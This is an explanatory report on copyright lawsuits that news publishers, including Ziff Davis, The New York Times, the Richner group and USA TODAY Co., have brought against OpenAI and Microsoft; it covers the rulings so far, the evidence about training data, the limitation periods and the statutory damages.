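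Stein also dismissed an unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that OpenAI had unfairly profited from the articles, because it repeated a copyright claim, as the misappropriation claim had. The contributory infringement and CMI removal claims survived for the reasons given in April. Stein allowed the federal trademark claim to continue only for Mashable, because Ziff Davis had not shown that its other six trademarks were widely known.

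Ziff Davis succeeded on its claim of distribution without CMI, on which the earlier plaintiffs had failed. It had examples of complete articles, some from ChatGPT and others from a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published on GitHub. Ziff Davis said the sample contained the full text of hundreds of its articles, and OpenAI's licence allowed anyone to copy or sell the data. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT merely displays text and does not distribute it. Stein disagreed, in part because OpenAI's terms of use purport to give users ownership of the answers. The WebText sample is particularly useful evidence because OpenAI published it, so nobody can say that a plaintiff's lawyer produced the copies with an unusual prompt.

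### The models outside the MDL

Ziff Davis's complaint also covered newer models than the other cases in the MDL. OpenAI asked for a stay of the claims about those models, and Stein granted it for nine:

- GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1
- o1 and its mini and pro versions
- o3 and its mini version
- o4-mini

Adding them would have required more documents and witnesses, and Stein did not want to delay a decision on the main copyright questions. The stay did not end these claims, but it means a ruling on the models already in the MDL will not automatically resolve them. The evidence could differ between models, for example if OpenAI used other sources or took stronger steps to prevent memorisation.

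OpenAI had also asked Stein to pause the claim about distribution without CMI. Stein refused because that claim relied on much of the same evidence as the removal claim, which was going ahead anyway.

### How *Cox v. Sony* changed the cases

The Supreme Court was already considering the internet provider Cox's appeal when Stein let Ziff Davis's contributory infringement claim continue. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) warned that Stein's standard might soon prove wrong.

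On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox against Sony Music and replaced the knowledge standard with a requirement of intent. The New York Times quotes the decision's two ways to prove intent in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). One is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

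On 11 June OpenAI argued that the decision barred the contributory claims of four news companies (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). It asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written claims and answers without weighing evidence. OpenAI's argument was strong because the publishers had relied on what it knew about its users, and ChatGPT has many lawful uses.

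The publishers did not defend these claims. On 25 June the Times offered to drop its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to users' infringement, along with its trademark claim. The Daily News papers made the same offer and also gave up their trademark claim under New York law (Daily News, 2026). OpenAI had agreed not to oppose the Daily News papers' changes on the condition that the papers could never bring those claims again.

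Both sets of newspapers also tried to strengthen their separate claim that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by OpenAI. They now alleged that Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI to infringe and had built a supercomputer tailored to that purpose. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), the Times said that Microsoft had designed the system exclusively for OpenAI and had arranged for it to favour Times articles. If true, this would distinguish Microsoft from an internet provider like Cox, which serves the general public. But a computer that can train a model on newspaper articles can also train one on licensed text, so the newspapers would have struggled to show that it had no substantial lawful use.

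On 6 August, Stein refused to allow the change, finding that the newspapers had not shown "good cause" for it so late in the case, according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). The newspapers had argued that they acted within about three months of the Supreme Court's decision and needed no new evidence. Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, noted that the ruling kept the newspapers from alleging deeper involvement by Microsoft in training OpenAI's models.

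Stein also dismissed the claims that the newspapers had offered to drop, this time with prejudice. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the orders. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already filed a new complaint without its contributory claim. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory and trademark claims too, but without prejudice for the nine paused models, so it could try to bring those claims again if it finds evidence that meets the new standard.

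In the August orders, Stein dismissed claims that the publishers had asked to drop. The contested part was the new theory against Microsoft, which Stein rejected because it came too late, without deciding whether it was true. OpenAI overstates the result when it describes the orders as further proof that the Times and Ziff Davis cases do not hold up under scrutiny.

Stein dismissed the contributory claims based on infringement by users, but did not expressly resolve the newspapers' original claim that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by OpenAI. That claim also depended on the old standard, so it would be hard to win after *Cox*.

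Stein gave the newspapers 15 days to file complaints that complied with the order. The eight Alden papers did so by 21 August, according to MLex's *Newspapers file amended US copyright claims against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). They still accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking millions of articles to build ChatGPT and Copilot.

### Why the Times still has a CMI claim

An October 2026 report said the Times's remaining claims were the same three as in USA TODAY Co.'s suit, including CMI removal. This seems to conflict with Stein's April 2025 dismissal of the Times's CMI claim against OpenAI.

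The Times brought its CMI removal claim again. Within two weeks of Stein's opinion, it asked to add the details that had saved the claims of the Daily News papers and the Center, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times seeks leave to file 2d Amended Complaint* (2025). It had filed the new complaint by 28 May 2025, according to MLex's *New York Times files second amended US copyright complaint against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2025).

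The CMI removal claim against OpenAI was still in place a year later. In its proposed complaint of June 2026, The New York Times (2026) marked the claims that it had dropped or that Stein had dismissed, and it left CMI removal in place against OpenAI but not Microsoft. Stein's August order did not affect that claim, and PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported in September that the publishers were still pursuing CMI removal. The October report is therefore correct about the Times's claims against OpenAI.

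### Claims still alive

The table lists the remaining claims in the news suits discussed so far. Each date marks the latest ruling that decided which claims could continue.

| Case | Date | Claims against OpenAI | Claims against Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 6 August 2026 | Direct infringement; vicarious infringement; CMI removal | Direct infringement; vicarious infringement; status of original contributory claim unclear |
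| Daily News and seven other Alden papers | 6 August 2026 | Direct infringement; vicarious infringement; CMI removal | Direct infringement; vicarious infringement; status of original contributory claim unclear |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 6 August 2026 | Direct infringement, except by summaries; CMI removal | Direct infringement |
| Ziff Davis | 6 August 2026 | Direct infringement through training and answers; CMI removal; distribution without CMI (all paused for the nine newer models) | Not sued |
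| The Intercept | 20 February 2025 | CMI removal | None |
| Raw Story and AlterNet | 4 December 2026 | CMI removal, revived on appeal | Not sued |

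## The second wave of news suits, November 2025 to September 2026

Between November 2025 and September 2026, publishers filed four more news suits against OpenAI in Manhattan. The smallest covered only U.S. News & World Report, and the largest covered nearly 400 local newspapers. In all four, the publishers repeat the central allegation of the earlier cases, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on articles without permission.

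| Plaintiffs | Filed | Titles | Defendants | Law firm | Claims first pleaded | Orders sought besides damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MediaNews Group newspapers | 26 November 2025 | 9 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Rothwell Figg | Copyright infringement; CMI removal | Destruction of GPT models and training sets containing their work |
| U.S. News & World Report | 26 November 2025 | 1 | OpenAI | Rothwell Figg | Direct and contributory infringement; CMI removal; trademark infringement, counterfeiting, false designation of origin and dilution | Not reported |
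| Richner Communications and 34 other publishers | 24 June 2026 | Nearly 400 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Platkin | Direct and vicarious infringement (five publishers only); CMI removal (all 35, against OpenAI only) | An end to the infringement; removal of registered works from models and training sets |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | 4 September 2026 | 2 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Klaris Law | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal; distribution without CMI; trademark dilution under federal, Washington and New York law | An end to the infringement and dilution; impoundment or destruction of models and training sets |

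### Nine more newspapers and U.S. News

The nine newspapers are the Boston Herald, Hartford Courant, Los Angeles Daily News, San Diego Union-Tribune, San Bernardino Sun, Boulder Daily Camera, Daily Press, The Morning Call and The Virginian-Pilot. MediaNews Group, Alden's newspaper chain, owns or manages all of them, according to Maio's *9 more newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft, alleging stolen content*. MediaNews Group also owns or manages the eight papers that sued in April 2024, and Steven Lieberman of Rothwell Figg represents both groups. The nine papers filed a separate case instead of joining the 2024 suit, and are asking for more than $10 billion.

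The papers placed chatbot answers beside their own articles to show that OpenAI had trained on their work. In examples from the San Diego Union-Tribune and the Daily Press, the matching words made up almost the whole paragraph, according to The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries*. The papers also argue that OpenAI sampled high-quality sources more often than others, giving professional journalism an outsized influence on the models.

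U.S. News, known for its education and financial rankings, sued on the same day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025), which describes both suits as being against OpenAI and Microsoft. But *U.S. News sues OpenAI for use of U.S. News rankings, articles*, a more detailed account from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, mentions only OpenAI as a defendant. Neither account covers the publisher's evidence about training data.

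Four of the seven claims in the U.S. News suit concern trademarks. Earlier news plaintiffs had sued for trademark dilution, which under federal law protects only nationally famous names. U.S. News added trademark infringement and counterfeiting, the use of a mark that is nearly identical to a registered one. To prove infringement, it must show that people are likely to be confused about who produced or approved the answer, but not that its name is famous. Such confusion is an obvious concern for a publisher of rankings, because a student who asks ChatGPT for the U.S. News list of law schools may assume that whatever list appears is the real one. The trademark claims could also survive a ruling that training is fair use, because they do not depend on copying.

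U.S. News included a claim for contributory infringement, four months before the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in the Cox case. The publishers that sued in June and September 2026 left it out, most likely because of that decision.

### The Richner group

Richner Communications publishes the Long Island Herald, and its 34 co-plaintiffs operate in 33 states (Richner Communications, 2026). One co-plaintiff, The Ogden Newspapers, has about 1,400 employees and a print circulation of about 300,000, while another, the publisher of The Rye Record in a New York suburb, has three employees. The group's lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general from 2022 to 2026, according to Courthouse News.

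A publisher with three employees could hardly afford a case against OpenAI and Microsoft alone. In a joint suit it can share the cost of lawyers and technical experts, but it does not gain the other publishers' rights. Only five of the 35 companies are suing for copyright infringement, because only they have listed registered works in the complaint:

- Arkansas Democrat-Gazette
- Concord Publishing House
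- H.S. Gere & Sons
- The New Mexican
- Newspapers of New Hampshire

The other 30 have only a claim for CMI removal, much like Raw Story and AlterNet. They too allege that OpenAI made unauthorised copies of their articles while removing the CMI, so the Second Circuit's decision of 4 December 2026 should help them.

The group's main evidence is a search of two public datasets by a consultant working for its lawyers. The consultant found text from 21 of the publishers in OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of WebText. The consultant also found more than 115 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the publishers' websites in C4, a filtered set of English pages from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl.

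Ogden's websites supplied 71 million of those tokens, more than half, but Ogden has no infringement claim. The five publishers with infringement claims supplied about 7.6 million in total. The New Mexican supplied 334, less than a typical news story, although OpenWebText contained nearly 15,000 tokens from its site.

The search makes it likely that OpenAI copied the larger publishers' articles, since it trained GPT-3 on a filtered version of Common Crawl. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI removed the articles' copyright management information (CMI). The publishers concluded that OpenAI had removed headlines, bylines and copyright notices because articles in C4 lacked them, but Google researchers created C4, so the missing information reflects Google's cleaning methods. OpenAI's statement that it used the Dragnet and Newspaper programs to build WebText is better evidence of removal, though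 the publishers only infer that it used similar methods for later models.

The Richner group offers no examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles. It relies on tests by the Times and other earlier plaintiffs, and alleges that OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions of ChatGPT that repeated articles in those tests. The publishers argue that those versions would have repeated their articles too. That may be true of some articles, but models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a widely shared Times investigation is more likely to be repeated than a report on a school board meeting in Ohio.

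### The Seattle Times and Newsday

The Seattle Times and Newsday set out their case in *The Seattle Times Company and Newsday LLC v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026). Their law firm, Klaris Law, was already involved in the MDL by February 2026, according to Law360.

The Seattle Times has unusually direct evidence that OpenAI used its website. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to WebText, and seattletimes.com ranked 221st. The newspapers do not cite a ranking for Newsday. They add that OpenAI sampled an expanded version of WebText more heavily than other sources when training GPT-3, so it made up 22% of the training mix despite containing less than 4% of the available tokens.

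They also tested the chatbot by giving it the headline and web address of a Seattle Times article about the Boeing 737 Max crashes. It repeated 88 consecutive words of the article. The New York Times had supplied the opening words of its articles in its own tests, so this prompt contained less of the text. The newspapers treat the result as proof that the model had memorised the article in training, but they do not explain how they ruled out the chatbot using the web address to fetch the page. If it did, the example would support a claim about grounding instead.

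Newsday's examples are less persuasive. Two of the four contain the same stock explanation of why the New York labor department compares jobs figures year over year, and in one, the chatbot attached Newsday's sentence to different employment figures. This suggests the model learned a phrase Newsday often printed, but it does not show that users can get whole articles for free. Another example, about the designer Kate Spade, is mostly facts, such as the number of stores, and copyright does not protect facts.

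Some of the newspapers' claims draw on Stein's earlier rulings. The newspapers allege that OpenAI distributes their work because its terms of use give users rights in the answers, a point Stein accepted in the Ziff Davis case. But unlike Ziff Davis, they offer only excerpts, not complete articles.

They also revived the theory that OpenAI and Microsoft exchanged copies without copyright management information (CMI) and cited the same remark by Satya Nadella that Stein had found unconvincing in April 2025. Their claim that Microsoft itself removed CMI will also need more support than the earlier publishers' versions, which Stein dismissed for lack of facts.

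The suit covers OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, including many outside the MDL's main dispute and the nine for which Stein had paused Ziff Davis's claims.

### Paywalls, trademarks and the destruction of models

The newspapers in three of the suits emphasise their paywalls. The nine MediaNews papers say the companies ignored paywalls and terms of use that banned scraping, and the Richner group alleges that crawlers copied articles from behind paywalls. The Seattle Times and Newsday give more detail about how their paywalls changed. The Seattle Times introduced a metered paywall in 2013 that allowed 15 free page views and now allows one. Newsday introduced a meter in January 2019 and closed its articles to non-subscribers completely in August 2022.

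OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, before Newsday had a complete paywall. A crawler might also have been able to read metered articles within the free allowance, without bypassing any barrier. The Richner group, The Seattle Times and Newsday don't explain how the companies got past the paywalls, and neither of their two complaints includes a claim under section 1201, which bans circumventing access controls. For now, the paywall allegation mainly supports their arguments about deliberate copying and lost subscriptions.

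The Seattle Times and Newsday also brought trademark claims, after The New York Times and the Alden papers had offered to drop theirs. The two newer plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT attributes invented stories to them, but their complaint gives no example comparable to the Chicago Tribune's one about an infant lounger.

The newspapers may also struggle to prove that their names are famous nationwide. Their readership evidence is largely regional, such as a figure of about 1.7 million adults a month in the Seattle-Tacoma area. Stein had accepted The Denver Post's name as plausibly famous, but only one of Ziff Davis's brand names. The state claims give the newspapers another way to win. The Seattle Times argues under Washington law that its name is famous within the state, and Newsday bases its New York claim on having a distinctive name.

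The Times, like the eight Alden papers, had already asked for the destruction of models, as The Decoder notes. The Richner group makes a narrower request, that its registered works be removed from models and training sets, which would directly benefit only the publishers with registrations. A developer can easily delete an article from a training set, but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model, so such an order might still require expensive retraining.

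Copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. To have a model destroyed, the publishers would probably have to show that it contains copies of their work or is a means of reproducing them. The dispute over memorisation therefore affects the remedy as well as infringement.

### Why the publishers sued when they did

In public, the publishers and their lawyers have mostly talked about the harm to journalism. Frank Pine, executive editor of MediaNews Group, said the companies had taken its journalism and "now they are stealing our audience" (Maio). Newsday spokesperson Tara Rogers said the two papers needed to protect their investment in original content (D'Auria, 2026, *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*).

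Falling readership could help explain the timing. The Seattle Times and Newsday cite industry figures showing that visits from search engines to mid-sized regional publishers fell by about 47% between December 2024 and December 2025, compared with about 22% for large national publishers. But much of that loss may be unrelated to OpenAI. One of the studies they cite to explain why readers click less is about the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Google is not a defendant.

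A more specific possible reason for the timing is the three-year limit on copyright claims. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the nine newspapers and U.S. News sued four days before the third anniversary. They thereby avoided an argument that the release should have alerted them to the copying. Their lawyers have not publicly given this as the reason, so it is an inference from the dates.

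The later plaintiffs ran a greater risk that the three-year limitations period would bar their claims about older copying. The Richner group says in its complaint that OpenAI's secrecy made the copying practically impossible to detect, and that publishers discovered it only "years later". That allegation helps under New York's discovery rule, but OpenAI can point out that the datasets the group's consultant searched had been public for years. For The Seattle Times and Newsday, the three-year period reaches back to 4 September 2023. Newsday's terms of service banning the use of its articles to train AI took effect about five weeks after that, on 12 October. Claims about recent copying are safer because each new infringement has its own three-year period.

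The older cases had also made it easier to sue. The nine newspapers wrote in their complaint that most of the earlier suits had "survived motions to dismiss largely intact" (quoted in MediaPost's *Nine Publishers Sue OpenAI And Microsoft For Alleged Copyright Violations*), and the Richner group made the same point. The new plaintiffs could reuse allegations that Stein had already found sufficient. New evidence from the older cases seems to have mattered less. OpenAI had disclosed its text-extraction programs in 2019, and it was still fighting an order to give the earlier plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs when the nine newspapers sued.

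Some publishers may have wanted a claim on file before Stein ruled on fair use. If OpenAI lost, they could negotiate or proceed right away, and until then they might not have to spend much. On 11 December 2025, Stein asked the nine newspapers, which had sued just over two weeks earlier, to explain why their case should not wait for summary judgment in four of the older ones. OpenAI's plans to go public could have been another incentive, since a company preparing to list its shares has reason to settle large claims. The Richner group sued about two weeks after news of OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing. The group mentioned the filing in its complaint but did not say that it had influenced the decision to sue.

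## The USA TODAY Co. complaint of 8 October 2026

USA TODAY Co. sued OpenAI about five weeks after The Seattle Times and Newsday did. By then Judge Stein had already settled many questions about which claims a news publisher could bring. The new 79-page complaint is narrower than most of the earlier ones. ChatGPT Is Eating the World identifies its three claims as the same three that remain in the Times's suit against OpenAI. The complaint does not name Microsoft as a defendant.

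### The company and its newspapers

USA TODAY Co., which changed its name from Gannett in late 2025, publishes the national daily USA TODAY and a large network of American local papers. It also owns Newsquest, a British publisher, and a digital marketing business. Gannett (2025) reported that its American sites had about 128 million visitors a month in the third quarter of 2025. The company's revenue is falling. It took in $519.2 million and lost $4.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026).

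The plaintiffs are 14 companies, USA TODAY Co. and 13 affiliates. The suit covers 19 newspapers whose articles OpenAI allegedly copied, so at least one of the companies must account for more than one newspaper. Some coverage mixes up the two counts. For example, the headline of a Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴 損害賠償2億5000万ドル超を請求*, describes 19 outlets as suing.

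Published accounts name at least ten of the titles:

- USA TODAY
- The Arizona Republic
- The Columbus Dispatch
- The Courier Journal (Louisville)
- The Des Moines Register
- Detroit Free Press
- The Indianapolis Star
- Milwaukee Journal Sentinel
- The Oklahoman
- The Tennessean

The suit covers 19 of the company's publications, fewer than a tenth of its network. Goodman and Sonka (2026), in *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, call these the company's "19 publications", but when the company, then called Gannett, announced a licence with the AI search company Perplexity in 2025, it described a network of over 200 local publications.

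Copyright registration may explain why USA TODAY Co. chose these titles, as it explains why only five of the 35 Richner publishers sued for infringement. USA TODAY Co. could still sue over its other papers, as Alden did when it sued over eight titles and later over nine more, but the longer it waits, the more likely it is to miss the time limit for claims over older copying.

### The three claims

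The first claim is for copyright infringement by OpenAI itself. Editor and Publisher reported that the publishers allege the company copied "hundreds of thousands" of their articles into ChatGPT's training data and then used them to answer readers' questions.

The second claim is for vicarious infringement, which requires someone else to have infringed. That could be a ChatGPT user who obtains and republishes an article, or one OpenAI company acting under the control of another, since the suit names several OpenAI entities, beginning with OpenAI Foundation. The claim is harder to prove if it depends on users, because OpenAI can then make the flat-fee argument that worked for Cox. A parent company would have more trouble denying that it benefits from its subsidiary's product.

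The third claim is that OpenAI removed copyright management information (CMI) from the articles. Stein has let several other publishers pursue this claim. USA TODAY Co. should have less trouble showing an injury than Raw Story did, because it alleges copyright infringement in the same suit. It still has to prove what OpenAI intended and knew.

Reports of the suit mention no trademark claim. They also mention no claim for distributing copies without copyright management information (CMI), a type of claim that has so far survived a motion to dismiss only in Ziff Davis's case.

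The publishers want more than $250 million in damages, a jury trial and the destruction of any GPT model trained on their journalism. 久遠 reported that they also want an order to stop OpenAI from using their content.

### The evidence about training

The most specific evidence is that WebText included 83,266 entries from usatoday.com, as the publishers claim, according to PayAuthors. That is more than the 56,781 web addresses that Raw Story and AlterNet together counted as their own in WebText.

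The number makes it hard to deny that OpenAI used USA TODAY's website, but it isn't a count of infringed works. Some of the entries may be duplicates, pages with little text, or stories whose copyright belongs to news agencies. The publishers will have to match the entries to articles they own and have registered.

The figure also covers only one of the 19 publications. Even if all 83,266 entries were separate articles, they would make up less than half of the "hundreds of thousands" that OpenAI allegedly copied, so the rest of the case about training must rely on other sources. The publishers allege that their articles reached GPT-3 and later models through Common Crawl and WebText2, an expanded version of WebText.

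Common Crawl very likely contained articles from large city newspapers. It is harder to show which articles survived OpenAI's filtering and which later models used them. The publishers could show this with OpenAI's own records, if they obtain them.

The complaint also includes OpenAI's well-known admission to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". PayAuthors attributes the statement to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the Daily News papers' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) cites a written submission by the company dated 5 December 2023. OpenAI also said there that a model trained only on old public-domain works might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

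The Daily News papers argue that if OpenAI needs copyrighted work, it should pay for it. The statement supports the publishers' view that their articles have value as training data, but it is not an admission of infringement, because OpenAI relies on fair use.

### Summaries instead of links

The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them. This is different from the allegation that it trained the models on the articles. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then, in later rounds, to respond in a particular way. A company could train its model on a lawful set of articles and still teach its chatbot to give answers that keep readers from visiting newspapers' websites.

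The publishers would have difficulty turning the allegation into a separate infringement claim, because Stein ruled against the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries. Evidence that OpenAI chose summaries over links would be more useful on fair use, where it could help the publishers show that ChatGPT replaces their articles. Such replacement counts against OpenAI under the first and fourth factors.

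USA TODAY Co.'s recent results offer mixed support for that argument. In November 2026 its chief executive, Michael Reed, blamed the fall in revenue partly on changes in how consumers search, which fits the theory that people read answers instead of articles. However, Google also shows AI summaries, and Editor and Publisher noted that the company's revenue from digital-only subscriptions grew in the same quarter. The publishers would need evidence that separates the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other changes online.

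### The GPT-5.6 answers

An exhibit to the complaint shows answers from GPT-5.6 that the plaintiffs say "retrieved and reproduced" their articles. The examples include articles from The Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press and The Tennessean, so they provide some direct evidence for the local papers, which the WebText figure doesn't.

The word "retrieved" suggests grounding, whereas the Times's best-known examples pointed to memorisation. A grounded answer may show that OpenAI copied the article that day, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI trained the model on it.

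These examples could still help the plaintiffs if a court decided that training is fair use. They may also be closer to normal use than the Times's prompts, because many people ask chatbots about recent news. How persuasive they are will depend on the prompts and on how much of each article appeared in the answer. OpenAI could repeat its complaint that publishers manipulate the chatbot if a prompt requested the full text of a named article, but not if it asked a simple question about local news.

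### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint as of 17 October 2026, the date of PayAuthors' summary. It also had not answered The Verge's request for comment when The Verge reported the suit. A federal defendant normally has at least three weeks to reply after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's early silence is not evidence of what its defence will be. It will almost certainly rely on fair use, as it has in the other cases.

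### How the suit compares with the earlier ones

The table compares only the claims against OpenAI. For the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis, it lists the claims that remained after Stein's rulings of 6 August 2026. For the other three suits, it lists the claims in the original complaints.

| Case | Defendants | Titles | Claims against OpenAI | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA TODAY Co. | OpenAI | 19 | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal | GPT-3 and later; examples from GPT-5.6 |
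| The New York Times | OpenAI, Microsoft | The Times and its other products | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal | Includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Daily News and seven other Alden papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | 8 | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal | Includes GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Ziff Davis | OpenAI | More than 45 publications and brands | Direct infringement; CMI removal; distribution without CMI | The main models in the MDL, plus nine newer ones for which the claims are paused |
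| Richner group | OpenAI, Microsoft | Nearly 400 | Direct and vicarious infringement (five publishers only); CMI removal | Includes GPT-3 and later models |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2 | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal; distribution without CMI; trademark dilution | GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra |

The complaint does not include a contributory infringement claim, probably because of *Cox v. Sony*. USA TODAY Co.'s law firm, Rothwell Figg, also represents the Times and the Daily News papers, which had already dropped their claims that OpenAI contributed to infringement by users.

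GPT-5.6 could make USA TODAY Co.'s suit harder to resolve together with the older ones, because this newer model is neither among those at the centre of the MDL nor one of the nine for which Stein paused Ziff Davis's claims.

### Why Microsoft may be missing

Reports of the suit don't explain why USA TODAY Co. left out Microsoft, but the two companies do business together. On 30 October 2025, Gannett announced that it had licensed content to Microsoft as part of the Publisher Content Marketplace, where AI developers can pay to use publishers' work. Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing* describes the marketplace as pay-per-use.

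USA TODAY Co. also helped design it. In *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*, Microsoft lists the company among the publishers whose advice shaped its licensing and pricing decisions. Microsoft first used the licensed articles to ground some answers from its Copilot chatbot. The companies were still on friendly terms four months before the lawsuit, when Microsoft's *USA TODAY brings AI into real newsroom workflows* (2026) described how the newspaper's journalists used AI to help with public records requests.

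This relationship is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. Raw Story and AlterNet also left out Microsoft, their news partner, when they sued in 2024. A licence for today's Copilot answers would not necessarily prevent a publisher from suing over past training. The parties could have agreed to give up such claims, but no such agreement appears in the public announcements.

The lawyers may instead have thought the claims against Microsoft were too weak, since Stein's rulings had narrowed the earlier publishers' cases against it. But the Times and the Daily News papers still had direct and vicarious claims against Microsoft, and The Seattle Times and Newsday sued it a month after Stein's August rulings. Rothwell Figg has sued Microsoft for some clients and left it out for another, U.S. News, which suggests the decision depends at least partly on the client.

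Because Microsoft is not a defendant, the suit does not seek to hold anyone liable for answers from Copilot or Bing. USA TODAY Co. also cannot recover any of Microsoft's profits in this suit. Other publishers consider Copilot and Bing an important part of their cases. The Seattle Times and Newsday, for example, allege that visits to Bing rose by more than 15% in the six weeks after Microsoft added OpenAI's models.

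USA TODAY Co. can still use evidence from Microsoft, which is not a defendant. The complaint cites a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct, and the publishers can ask the court to order Microsoft to provide documents or witnesses.

### What the company's AI licences add

Before the Microsoft licence, Gannett had signed a 2025 agreement with Perplexity to license content from USA TODAY and its local network. Perplexity uses the content in its search answers and in its web browser, Comet, and shares advertising revenue with Gannett. Gannett's employees also received access to Perplexity's software. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

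Both deals could help USA TODAY Co. under the fourth fair-use factor because they show that AI companies will pay to use its articles in chatbot and search answers. GPT-5.6 allegedly did something very similar without payment, so the licences are strong evidence of a market for grounding. They are weaker evidence of a market for training data, because the public descriptions of the deals concern the use of articles in answers.

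OpenAI buys licences from other news organisations. The Columbia Journalism Review counted nearly 20 media groups that had signed agreements with OpenAI by late 2025. USA TODAY Co. alleges that OpenAI took its articles without asking for a licence. The Times, by contrast, says it negotiated with OpenAI for months before suing.

### The three-year limit

The three-year limit on copyright claims reaches back to 8 October 2023 for this suit. It also applies to CMI claims, because section 1202 is in the copyright title of the U.S. Code.

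The strongest training evidence is also the oldest. It concerns WebText, which OpenAI assembled for GPT-2, its 2019 model. The claims over that copying will fail if OpenAI shows that the publishers should have discovered it before October 2023.

OpenAI has a better argument here than it had against the Times, because ChatGPT was already famous by that date. OpenAI had also published a list of the websites that contributed most to WebText. If the 83,266 figure comes from that list, OpenAI could argue that USA TODAY Co. might have found the same evidence years earlier.

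The publishers can answer that ChatGPT's popularity did not reveal which articles OpenAI had used. Stein accepted a similar argument from the Times. The Times's lawsuit, which drew wide attention to the issue, came in December 2023, more than two months after the cut-off. But a public list that includes usatoday.com would be much more specific than the general description of training data that Stein found insufficient in the Times's case.

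The time limit is unlikely to end the whole suit. The publishers can still sue over articles that OpenAI copied for later models after October 2023, if they can prove the copying. The alleged copying by GPT-5.6 is recent enough to fall within the limit.

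## How the demand for more than $250 million compares

USA TODAY Co. and its affiliates are asking for more than $250 million. No court has assessed that sum, and a jury could award more or less. Federal rules require plaintiffs to state what relief they want, but a copyright suit need not name a figure, and some of the other news publishers did not name one. Editor and Publisher reported the demand without explaining how the publishers reached the figure, and PayAuthors' summary of the complaint does not mention a sum.

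A copyright owner can recover its own losses and the infringer's profits if it can prove them, or it can choose statutory damages, which are set by law and do not require proof of loss. It can choose at any time before final judgment, and The Seattle Times and Newsday expressly kept both options open in their complaint. Statutory damages appeal to news publishers because it is hard to prove how much one article added to ChatGPT's value or how many subscribers a newspaper lost because of ChatGPT.

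### The statutory ranges

Section 504(c) of Title 17 allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the defendant infringed wilfully, meaning it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. The total depends on the number of works, not copies, so a publisher normally gets one award for an article even if OpenAI trained several models on it. Section 1203(c) sets a separate range of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation involving copyright management information, such as the removal of a byline.

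| Amount | What it applies to | Number needed for $250 million | Number needed for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | Minimum per infringed work | 333,333 | 13.3 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum per infringed work | 8,333 | 333,333 |
| $150,000 | Maximum per wilfully infringed work | 1,667 | 66,667 |
| $2,500 | Minimum per CMI violation | 100,000 | 4 million |
| $25,000 | Maximum per CMI violation | 10,000 | 400,000 |

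If OpenAI copied 200,000 articles, the low end of the "hundreds of thousands" alleged, and each article qualified for its own award, the total would be between $150 million and $30 billion. An award of $250 million would be near the bottom of that range, averaging $1,250 per article.

This arithmetic illustrates the scale of the demand but not how the plaintiffs arrived at it, because several unrelated calculations give nearly the same total. At the minimum rate of $2,500, 100,000 CMI violations come to exactly $250 million. The 83,266 WebText entries from usatoday.com come to $249.8 million at $3,000 each, roughly the rate in a settlement between book authors and the AI company Anthropic. The publishers may have used one of these methods, used a different one, or chosen a round number.

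Juries have little guidance on how much to award within the statutory ranges. The *Texas Law Review* paper *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* criticises section 504(c) because its only standard is what the court considers "just", with no stated purpose for the damages.

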